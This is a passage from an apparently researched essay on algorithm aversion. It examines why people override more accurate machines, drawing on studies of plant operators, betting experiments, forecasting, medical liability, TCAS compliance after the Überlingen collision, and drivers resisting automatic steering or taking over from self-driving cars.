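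Waymo's own figures are more favourable. In September 2026 the company reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected from human drivers. The company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

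A comparison per mile is fair only if both kinds of driver face similar roads, traffic and weather, and if both sets of records are equally complete. Human drivers will look safer than they are if people fail to report minor crashes, and so will driverless taxis if they avoid the most difficult roads. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but the errors would have to be very large to cancel out a threefold difference in crash rates.

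The median respondent in Shariff's first survey thought their own driving would reduce accidents by 66 per cent, almost the same as the Institute's 68 per cent. If Americans still rate themselves as highly, nearly half of them may believe they drive at least as safely as a Waymo car. Publishing Waymo's crash record would do little to persuade these people to let the car drive, even if they accepted every figure.

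Some people are uneasy about driverless cars for other reasons. Turnbull (2026), an Atlanta traffic columnist, describes anything unmanned as "unnerving" in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*. But many others are willing to ride in them. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That total leaves out everyone who refused to ride, and it is little evidence about people who would otherwise drive themselves, because a taxi passenger isn't driving whether the driver is a person or a machine.

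## Distrust of the machine or attachment to one's own control

A driver who takes the wheel back from a self-driving car may think the car drives badly, may think it drives well but she drives better, or may just want to be the one driving. A good crash record is evidence against the first reason. It counts against the second only if she also learns how safely she drives herself, and it is irrelevant to the third.

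*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a dozen possible causes of the preference for human judgement, including a wish for control and a belief in one's own special skill. Several of these can lead a person to make the same decision to override a machine, so researchers have to hold some constant to see the effect of another.

### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

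Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave partly to three automatic controllers. As faults came and went, the operators rated how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, concluded that people weigh one against the other:

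use the automatic controller if trust in it > confidence in controlling by hand.

A model built on trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The fit was close partly because the model also allowed for each operator's bias, which matched their general attitude to automation.

The rule explains how someone can reject a better machine without distrusting it. Suppose again that a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person in 80, and that two operators hold different beliefs about these rates.

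| | Machine's accuracy | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **True figures** | 90% | 80% |
| **What an overconfident operator believes** | 90% | 92% |
| **What a distrustful operator believes** | 75% | 80% |

Both operators work by hand, and each makes ten more mistakes per 100 cases than the machine would. The distrustful one has misjudged the machine, so evidence of its accuracy should change his mind. The overconfident one already knows how accurate the machine is, so she needs to see her own record instead. Praise for the machine would persuade her only if she came to believe it was right more than 92 per cent of the time, which is false and could lead her to accept bad advice later. Many drivers may be in her position, since Shariff's respondents rated their own driving so highly.

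An operator may override a machine out of distrust or out of attachment to their own control, and the override looks the same either way. Lee found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so frequent checking may be a better sign of distrust than an override.

Operators in the simulated plant also seemed slow to lose confidence in their own control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) looked at what people did before severe accidents. When a disturbance made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to the automatic controllers, even when manual control led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when a fault disabled automatic control, but they had no alternative, so the comparison is not quite even. Those who kept manual control may also have been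 too busy to hand it over, or afraid that changing methods in the middle of a crisis would make things worse. Still, distrust of the machine does not easily explain their behaviour, since their own control was failing.

### Refusing a machine that people know is better

The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues asked people to spot soldiers in pictures. The participants relied on themselves even though the researchers had told them that an automated aid did better, which makes overconfidence a less convincing explanation here.

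Dzindolet's group later distinguished two kinds of error in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* (Beck, McKinney and colleagues, 2009). People make an appraisal error when they cannot tell whether they or the machine would do better, and an intent error when they know which would do better but disregard that knowledge. The researchers suspected that intent errors come from competing with the machine, and called this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

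To test the idea, they told each operator how many errors the operator and an automated device had made on a target detection task. Some operators then chose between relying on their own performance and relying on the device, while others chose between another person and the device. A general dislike of machines should have affected both groups. But the operators who could rely on themselves were less likely to use the device, whether it was the better choice or the worse one.

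Logg's participants also chose an algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgement, but nobody had given them scores, so many may have expected to outperform it. Beck's operators had less reason to expect this because they had seen their scores. But a score describes past rounds, and a person who made 20 errors may feel that half of them were slips and that the next round will go better. Many participants in the 2015 experiments similarly expected people to improve. Some apparent intent errors may therefore be appraisal errors about future performance.

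If the errors are intentional, publishing the machine's accuracy will not correct them. It might help more to stop presenting the machine as a rival, for example by scoring the person and the machine as a team. Any such remedy has a drawback, because Beck's operators' attachment to their own performance also protected them from relying on a bad machine.

### What people pay to keep control

A better way to rule out overconfidence is to ask people to estimate the odds and then see whether they act on their estimates. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, did this in an experiment without a machine. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, were about to take a quiz of ten logic questions, and each had an anonymous partner who would take a different quiz. They saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they,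 or their partner, would get it right.

They then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner correctly answered a question from his quiz. As they chose, they saw only the two percentages they had given earlier.

Because the computer picked the questions at random, someone with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to do so in 56.3 per cent of the 813 choices. They actually did so in 59.9 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the excess over 50 per cent came from overconfidence. The rest came from what Owens and colleagues call the control premium, the money people give up to have the result depend on themselves.

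The premium was small, and participants were less willing to pay for control when it cost more. When the two percentages were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 53.8 per cent their estimates implied. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. On average they gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 of expected winnings, or 8 to 15 per cent of what a bet typically earned. Participants differed widely. By the stricter of the two methods, 45 of 69 had no premium, 18 paid to keep control and 6 paid to avoid it.

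Owens, Grossman and Fackler gave a wider gap in the published version of *The Control Premium* (2014) than in the working paper. They reported that participants should have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time and did so 64.9 per cent of the time. In the working paper, 64.9 per cent is the figure for a separate group, who saw the questions while choosing and never estimated any odds, so the wider gap may come from comparing different people. Seeing one's own estimates on the screen probably does discourage a costly choice, as the researchers suggest, but the working paper's smaller gap is the safer measure because it compares people's choices with their own beliefs.

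People may also bet on themselves because they know their own abilities better than a stranger's, and so are surer of their own odds. To test this, the researchers gave some participants the partner's score on an earlier quiz, his own estimate of his chances, and the share of previous participants who had answered his question correctly. Across all choices in this group, the premium almost vanished (0.4 percentage points). But a few people who repeatedly bet against themselves had pulled that figure down, and the average premium per person was higher than in the other groups. Owens and colleagues conclude that the wish for control is separate from a dislike of unclear odds, but the test leaves some doubt.

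Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used algorithms in place of a partner. They analysed the decisions of 50 people who repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right choice won £10, and in others the wrong one lost £10. The results were random, so everyone was right about half the time. After 120 rounds, participants could hand each choice over to a different algorithm, whose success rate and fee they could see. Handing over was the better option in half of these rounds, but participants did it in only about 29 per cent.

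| | Kept the choice when the algorithm was the better option | Used the algorithm when it was the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| **By the true odds: gains** | 47.3% | 5.2% |
| **By the true odds: losses** | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| **By participants' own beliefs: gains** | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| **By participants' own beliefs: losses** | 42.3% | 7.9% |

Participants were a little overconfident, believing they were right 57 per cent of the time. The lower half of the table adjusts for this, and they still kept the choice far too often. They kept it as readily when they could lose money as when they could win it, which counts against the idea that people hand over unpleasant decisions to avoid regretting them.

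In the rounds with gains, a participant's own guess was worth £5 on average, but the average participant became as likely as not to use an algorithm only when it was worth £8.15. They would still have leaned slightly towards guessing if an algorithm that was always right had charged £2 and left them with a certain £8. After allowing for overconfidence, the premium they placed on their own guesses was £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses.

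These premiums are much larger than the ones Owens found. Perhaps people pay more to avoid giving control to a machine than to a person, but the experiment had no human advisers, so it did not test that. Participants may also have acted on hunches. The researchers asked them to look for rules, "if any", that made some shapes better than others, and measured confidence with a single question at the end. Someone who expected to be right 57 per cent of the time overall could still have felt sure about a particular pair.

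Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that participants knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how well they had delegated matched, on average, their actual performance. This evidence is limited, because participants could have known that they made the wrong decision about delegating in about a quarter of rounds without realising that nearly all of those mistakes were choices they should have delegated but kept.

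Owens found a premium with no machine present, so the reluctance to hand decisions to machines is at least partly a reluctance to hand them to anyone. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues found something similar in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. Participants in an X-ray screening task received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and they often disregarded both.

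People who value control for its own sake need to keep some of it, but a little may be enough. When Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, how much they could change them made little difference to whether they would use the algorithm. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the algorithm was superior. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest a different remedy, stressing how much worse the outcome will be if people decide for themselves. That fits Owens's finding that people gave up control when it became expensive, but Bobadilla-Suarez's participants could see the success rates and fees in every round and still kept choosing for themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe also point out that some people find decisions stressful and would be glad to leave them to an algorithm. The six people who paid to avoid control presumably felt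 this way.

### Hoping for a perfect answer

People may also reject a better machine because of how they feel about errors of different sizes. Berkeley Dietvorst, who led the 2015 experiments, and Soaham Bharti ran nine studies with 4,820 participants for *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. They found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one off by 10 and one off by 12.

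Suppose that a machine's forecast is always off by 5, while a person's is off by 0 or by 12 with equal chance. The person's average error is 6, so the machine is better on average. But imagine someone whose displeasure grows with the square root of the error:

- machine: √5 ≈ 2.24
- person: ½ × √0 + ½ × √12 ≈ 1.73

This individual prefers the person, because a good chance of being exactly right makes up for the risk of being far out.

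The example also shows why people might abandon machines when events are hard to predict. If the machine were always off by 1, its errors would cause displeasure of 1, against 1.73 for the person's, and the same individual would choose the machine. As the task becomes less predictable, the machine's error grows, and the individual switches to the person once it passes 3. The machine's average error is still lower than the person's until it reaches 6, so between 3 and 6 the individual rejects the better forecaster. This assumes that the person's errors stay the same as the task gets harder. That would rarely be true, but people may well believe it of themselves.

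Dietvorst and Bharti tested this by giving people forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, so its errors came only from chance. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty increased, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Their choice depended more on whether they thought their own prediction had the better chance of being perfect.

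The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* interprets the finding to mean that people trust themselves, but not computers, to take risks. The other experiments suggest a more general explanation, that people's attitude to error can affect their choice even when they have no control to protect and no human to favour. Participants choosing between two forecasting models with the same average performance preferred the one that was more likely to be nearly perfect, although it was also more likely to be badly wrong, and were even willing to pay extra for it.

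People also seem to compare the machine with what they hope for, when they should compare it with the alternative. Chicago Booth describes another of Dietvorst's studies, in which researchers told participants that an algorithm did not usually perform well enough to reach their goal. The participants kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. The forecaster that misses the goal less often is still the better choice, even if both usually miss it.

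Perfectionism does not explain everything, since the model's mistakes in the 2015 airline experiment put off even some people who thought it was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast.

Whether this taste for risk is a mistake depends on how harm varies with the size of the error. If only the exact diagnosis will save a patient, a small error is as bad as a large one, and it makes sense to choose whoever is right more often. But where safety is at stake, harm often grows faster than the error. A car that stops a metre too far forward may only alarm a pedestrian, while one that stops five metres too far may kill them. If harm grows with the square of the error, the machine in the example causes 25 units of harm each time, and the person causes 72 on average (half of 144). Anyone who prefers the person in that case accepts a greater risk of disaster for a chance of a perfect result,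 which is almost the opposite of insisting on human review as insurance against a machine's worst mistakes.

The remedy for this cause is to show people how often each forecaster is badly wrong and how accurate any forecaster could be. A machine that misses by 5 is less disappointing to people who know that no forecaster can reliably do better. Dietvorst suspected that people may be more patient with machine-learning systems, because these can improve and so seem more likely to approach perfection, but he had not tested this.

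### Who takes the blame

Someone who has to answer for the result may not choose the most accurate option, because the decision that is best for a patient, for example, can be riskier for the doctor. She may rely too little on a computer because she fears that if she follows it and it is wrong, people will ask why she let a machine decide. Or she may rely on it too much because she fears that if she overrides it and is wrong, her records will show that she ignored the right answer.

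In the earlier example of 100 cases, a doctor who always follows the machine when they disagree makes 8 errors, and one who always overrides it makes 18. If every error brings equal blame, following the machine is safer for the doctor as well as for the patients. A doctor who wants only to avoid blame would therefore have reason to override it only if an error made by following brought more than 2.25 times (18/8) as much blame as an error made by overriding.

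Legal liability for errors is therefore not enough on its own to explain why a doctor would reject better advice. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, presents an economic model that helps to show why. Doctors on a consultation website can either quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or make their own, which takes more effort and is right 95 per cent of the time. If a doctor has to pay a share *s* of the loss from each error, she makes her own diagnosis when

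*s* × loss × (0.95 − 0.90) > cost of the extra effort.

With a loss of 2,000 and an effort cost of 60, the doctor makes her own diagnosis if her share of the loss is above 60 per cent. If the loss doubles to 4,000, a share above 30 per cent is enough, so higher stakes make her less willing to rely on the AI. Xiao assumes that the doctor is more accurate than the AI, so the doctor's caution is good for patients. If the AI were more accurate, the left side of the inequality would be negative and the inequality could never hold. Liability would then give her another reason to accept the AI's diagnosis, besides saving effort.

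Blame can cause algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if people who follow a machine are blamed more than people who trust themselves. Renier's participants found an algorithm's mistake less acceptable than a human's, but they were judging whoever made the decision, and might be more lenient towards a doctor who had relied on a machine in good faith. Reputation can also matter before anything goes wrong, as for the less skilled workers in Weitzner's model. Johnson's participants, by contrast, may have followed the machine to share the responsibility.

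A doctor who rejects a machine's advice for fear of blame needs to know that her hospital, and any court that hears the case, will judge her decision by how reasonable it was given what she knew at the time, whether she followed the machine or overrode it. She may already believe that the machine is better, so she does not need more evidence of its accuracy or a chance to adjust its output.

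## What pilots, drivers and plant operators do in an emergency

A doctor can usually take a few minutes to decide whether to follow a computer, but a pilot who receives a collision warning has about five seconds to start responding. People under that much pressure may act against a machine without choosing to. A driver may grip a wheel by reflex when it suddenly turns. A pilot may make the right manoeuvre too late, or may have a conflicting order from an air traffic controller. People show a preference for their own judgement only if they understand the machine's instruction and deliberately do something else.

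### How a collision-avoidance system guides a crew

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, short for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It is a last resort, for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. An encounter goes like this:

1. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through signals from their transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude, and shows their positions on a cockpit display.
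2. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the aircraft's symbol turns amber. The crew looks for it and prepares to manoeuvre.
3. If TCAS calculates that the two aircraft may collide, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "level off, level off". The instruments mark the vertical speeds to avoid in red and, where necessary, the ones to fly in green. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.
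4. The pilot must start to respond within five seconds.
5. TCAS recalculates every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory. The pilot then has two and a half seconds to respond to the change.
6. After a "clear of conflict" message, the crew returns to its assigned altitude.

Blajev and Drozdowski estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that the collision-avoidance system TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots follow its advisories better. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, recommends in *SIB 2013-11R1* that flight manuals tell pilots to respond to an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, explains the exceptions in *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS, but a pilot who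 can see the other aircraft must still follow the advisory. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

EUROCONTROL also distinguishes four ways a response can fail. The crew may miss the advisory, misunderstand it, decide against it, or try to follow it but fly it badly. In an earlier version of TCAS, the message "adjust vertical speed, adjust" caused many misunderstandings. Some pilots increased their rate of climb or descent when they should have reduced it. On a radar screen, they would have seemed to be going against the advisory, although they were trying to follow it. The current version uses "level off, level off" instead.

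### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of the air traffic centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, reconstructs the last minute.

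| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| **43** | Controller begins an order to descend quickly | |
| **36** | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; pilot starts to descend about two seconds later |
| **29** | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges it | |
| **22** | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
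| **13** | | Crew tells Zurich that it is descending on a TCAS advisory |
| **8** | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the advisory and understood it. Three seconds after it sounded, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight and was sitting behind the pilots, asked, "Descend?" The pilot at the controls pulled back a little, which kept the descent from getting steeper, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated the order to descend. When TCAS called for a faster climb, the copilot again pointed out the instruction to climb.

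This was algorithm aversion in the broad sense, because the crew followed a person instead of a machine, but it is weak evidence that they preferred a person's judgement. The controller's order came first, and the pilot was already acting on it when the advisory sounded. The crew then had to disobey one of two conflicting orders, with no clear rule for choosing between them. The BFU investigators listed the rules on TCAS among the causes, calling them "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The controller was working alone that night while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years.

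Overriding TCAS is also riskier than overriding a forecasting formula, because the other crew may be relying on the same system. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, as they were supposed to, and died because the Tupolev's crew did not follow theirs. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing's crew had ignored the advisory and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below them. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, EUROCONTROL said afterwards that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

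The TCAS software of the time also did not reverse its advisories if two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude as they climbed or descended together. The current version can detect that one crew is not complying and reverse the other crew's advisory, if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

### What radar recordings show

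Accidents like Überlingen are too rare to show how pilots usually respond. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) therefore examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. In *What's going on up there?*, an article on the study's first edition, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) calculated that an advisory occurred once in every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

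The researchers scored the responses in two ways. In Method A, they checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. In Method B, they allowed the pilot five seconds to react, assumed a normal rate of acceleration, and checked whether the vertical speed had changed as much as it should have by then.

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
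| **Followed** | 38% | 55% |
| **Too weak** | 24% | 31% |
| **No response** | no separate category | 9% |
| **Opposite direction** | 34% | 1% |
| **Excessive** | 4% | 4% |

Method A covers 1,032 advisories and excludes the other 144 because radar could not show what they required. The published totals for Method B cover 894 advisories and omit some of the shorter level-off advisories, but including them does not change any of the rounded percentages.

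Method A's finding that a third of pilots seem to have done the opposite of what TCAS told them is misleading. International standards assume that a pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after an advisory, a pilot who takes the full five seconds to react has manoeuvred for three seconds and changed the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute. If the pilot was climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when told to level off, the aircraft would still be climbing at about 650. Method A could count that as an opposite response, although the pilot did what the standards expect.

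About 90 per cent of the opposite responses under Method A were to level-off advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski examined such cases and found that most of the pilots had levelled off late. The share of opposite responses also fell to 17 per cent among advisories that lasted long enough to check after 12 seconds, and to 11 per cent among those that could be checked after 16. Method A allows slightly more time than it seems to, because radar may pick up an advisory up to three seconds after the crew receives it, so some pilots have up to 11 seconds to respond.

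Some pilots may respond late to TCAS on purpose. TCAS often issues a level-off advisory when an aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet above that altitude. TCAS calculates that the two may collide, but the pilot knows that she is about to level off anyway. Many people in aviation believe that pilots in this position often keep climbing to their assigned altitude before levelling off. If so, they are making a small override based on information that TCAS doesn't have. Radar data don't show which pilots did this and which were slow to react.

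Advisories to climb or descend are better evidence, because following them usually means leaving the planned flight path. Only about a third of pilots followed these advisories properly, even under the more lenient Method B. In 63 of 270 cases, or 23 per cent, radar showed no response after eight seconds. Of these, 41 advisories were still active four seconds later, and 36 of those pilots had still not responded. Slow reactions can hardly explain no response after 12 seconds. These pilots may have decided to ignore the advisory, failed to notice it, or had a good reason not to follow it, but Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons.

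Responses also varied by type of flight. Under Method B, 59 per cent of airline pilots followed their advisories, compared with 40 per cent of business-jet pilots and 41 per cent of a small group of military and other pilots. Six per cent of airline pilots did not respond at all, compared with 16 per cent of business-jet pilots and 30 per cent of the military and other group.

In the few very close encounters recorded, pilots who followed an advisory to climb passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 297 feet for those who did not respond. These averages give only a rough idea of the danger, because the first comes from two cases and the second from 17.

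### Why pilots say they did not follow an advisory

The best source on why pilots don't follow resolution advisories is a 2016 survey by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA. Of the 3,800 pilots who took part, 37 per cent had received an advisory in the previous five years, and 15 per cent of those, or about 210 pilots, had not followed one. Blajev and Drozdowski report these pilots' main reasons.

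| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Saw or avoided the other aircraft by eye | 45% |
| Advisory was too short | 15% |
| Close to the ground | 11% |
| Approaching a parallel runway | 5% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Only about ten pilots gave distrust as their main reason, while about 95 relied on what they could see. Most of these 95 seem to have deliberately overridden TCAS because they were confident in their own eyes. Pilots whose advisory ended before they could act, or who were too close to the ground to descend, did not show a preference for their own judgement. After EUROCONTROL excluded cases with a valid reason for not following the advisory, seeing the other aircraft accounted for more than 70 per cent of the remaining cases.

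A pilot who sees the other aircraft has information that TCAS lacks, since TCAS uses only transponder signals. But the sighting is less reliable than it feels. According to FlightGlobal, EASA warned that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory, and that what pilots see can mislead them, especially at night. The pilot also can't know what the other crew is about to do. Almost a minute before the Überlingen collision, the Tupolev's commander said he had the other aircraft in sight. The navigator later said it would pass beneath them.

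Pilots sometimes override TCAS because the advised manoeuvre looks wrong. EUROCONTROL describes one incident in which a crew received an advisory to descend while another aircraft was climbing below. The crew understood the advisory but chose to do nothing, because they believed it would be more dangerous to descend towards climbing traffic.

If pilots mostly ignore TCAS because they can see the other aircraft, they should ignore it more often at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly and are easier to spot. In the survey, 46 per cent of the advisories that pilots did not follow, or could not follow precisely, came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14 per cent of those they followed, which supports this explanation. But the radar study found poor responses at high altitude too. Above about 29,000 feet, only 4 of 28 pilots correctly followed an advisory to climb, as judged by Method A.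 Most of the others responded too weakly, perhaps because they were reluctant to manoeuvre sharply or flew the manoeuvre badly.

The survey is limited because it relied on volunteers' memories of events up to five years old, and because "I could see the other aircraft" is a more flattering explanation than "I was confused". The survey suggests that pilots do not follow about 11 per cent of advisories, far fewer than the 45 per cent they failed to follow correctly under Method B. Many pilots who respond too weakly probably believe they have complied, which would help explain the difference.

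Surprise may explain some of the poor responses. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots reacted better in real encounters if the advisories in their training had come without warning from the instructor. The two groups of pilots and their instructors may have differed in other ways too, but a stronger preference for one's own judgement is unlikely to explain the difference. An autopilot that flies the advisory would also prevent slow and weak responses, although a crew could still switch it off.

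### Drivers who fight the steering wheel

Drivers have even less time than pilots. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015) put 40 people in a driving simulator where the car steered by itself when a collision was imminent. Most of them held the wheel tightly or steered against the car, which made the system less effective. Most also did not notice that the car had steered.

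Drivers cannot have decided to override a system if they did not know it had acted. Fricke and colleagues compare gripping the wheel tightly to an automatic reflex. When they told the same drivers to hold the wheel loosely and repeated the emergency, significantly fewer gripped it tightly. If the tight grip had come from an attitude to machines, an instruction would probably not have changed it so easily.

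Hesse, Schieben and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center then tried to stop this reflex from interfering with automatic steering. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance* describes three experiments in which an obstacle appeared so suddenly that drivers could avoid it only by swerving. The researchers also tested false activations, in which the system swerved for no reason. They counted a driver as having controlled a false activation if the car moved less than 0.85 metres sideways.

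| Experiment | Automatic steering | Avoided the crash | Controlled a false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | None | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| | Strong turn of the wheel | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track | None | 0 of 15 | not tested |
| | Wheel connected | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| | Wheel briefly disconnected | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Second simulator | None | 0 of 15 | not tested |
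| | Wheel disconnected until the driver steered firmly against the car | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

In the first experiment, the car turned the wheel with considerable force, but many drivers still resisted it and crashed. On the test track, the researchers used a car with electronic steering, so they could disconnect the wheel from the tyres. For half a second, turning the wheel had no effect on the car's direction. For the next 0.3 seconds, drivers could regain control by steering against the car, and after that they regained it automatically. Almost everyone avoided the obstacle when the wheel was disconnected, and nobody did when it was connected.

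When the system swerved for no reason, the reflex that had made its correct intervention useless protected drivers instead. The car moved only 17 centimetres sideways on average with the wheel connected, but 1.82 metres, enough to leave its lane, with the wheel disconnected. The cars were travelling at 30 kilometres per hour in this test, compared with 50 in the emergency.

If leaving the lane did as much harm as hitting the obstacle, then on these figures disconnecting the wheel would be worthwhile only with fewer than about 14 false activations for every 15 real emergencies. Leaving the lane is often harmless, which would allow for more false activations, but it could also take the car into oncoming traffic. Real emergencies are so rare that false activations could easily outnumber correct ones, as with missile warnings.

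In the third experiment, Hesse and colleagues tried to let drivers correct the system without the reflex interfering. Drivers regained control only when they turned the wheel more than 22 degrees against the car. On the test track, drivers had stayed below that angle in real emergencies and exceeded it in false activations. Every driver in the third experiment regained control after a false activation, but it took them about 0.7 seconds on average. By then the car, travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, was leaving its lane. Even if a driver had reacted in half a second, the car would have moved more than 0.85 metres sideways.

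The cars still moved much less in false activations (1.7 to 2 metres) than in real emergencies (about 3 metres). Hesse and colleagues conclude that drivers were checking whether the manoeuvre was justified and trying to stop it if it was not. So drivers use some judgement within the first second, but too late for it to help them.

Most drivers also brake when they act alone, even if swerving would work better, according to *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2015), which covers the test-track experiment. A driver who brakes while the car is steering may therefore be doing what she would have done in any car.

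Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka (2023), in *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)*, studied drivers in a simulated car that drives itself but may ask them to take over. Many drivers intervened while the car was steering away from a collision. Those who intervened when the sideways forces were especially high tended to increase the danger.

### Taking over from a car that is coping

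Drivers who take control before there is an emergency have more time to think, so their actions are better evidence of their preferences. In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) asked 23 researchers at a Japanese automotive institute to ride in a simulated car that drove itself along a residential street. Each participant faced 12 situations in which a stopped vehicle blocked the lane and the car had to pass it on the side used by oncoming traffic. The car could handle all 12 without help and never signalled the driver to take over. Participants still took over in 57 of the 276 cases, or 21 per cent.

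| Oncoming traffic | Took over |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| Close | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Far away | 34 of 92 (37%) |

People took over most often when the nearest vehicle was about 266 metres away, which suggests that fear of an immediate crash was not the main reason. The car waited in these cases because it calculated that the gap was too short to pass at a safe speed. Participants who took over completed the manoeuvre faster than the car did. Some may have been impatient, while others said they were worried that the car could not detect distant vehicles.

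These were deliberate overrides, but they do not show algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Muslim and colleagues had told participants that the car would not ask for help, but had not told them that it could handle every situation. Someone who thinks a car may have missed an approaching vehicle has a good reason to brake. Twelve of the 23 said they were confident in the car's decisions, nine felt generally safe but disliked some of its behaviour, and only two had concerns about safety.

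Drivers on real roads give a similar mixture of reasons. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems (Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving Beta). Many of their reasons concerned the car's performance. They took over when it steered erratically, drifted towards other traffic or ran a red light, or when they expected it to fail in bad weather or on an unusual road. Tesla had told users of Full Self-Driving Beta to supervise it constantly because it might fail at the worst moment, so drivers who took over early were often following instructions.

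Other reasons for taking over had little to do with accuracy. Some drivers took over because they enjoyed driving, were in a hurry, or felt embarrassed by how the car was behaving in front of other road users. Others did so because a passenger was uncomfortable. Taking over to enjoy driving is the clearest example of valuing control for its own sake. The interviews cannot show how common each reason is, because the participants came from online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and 91 per cent were men. People who dislike the technology enough never to use it would not have taken part.

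### The operators at Three Mile Island

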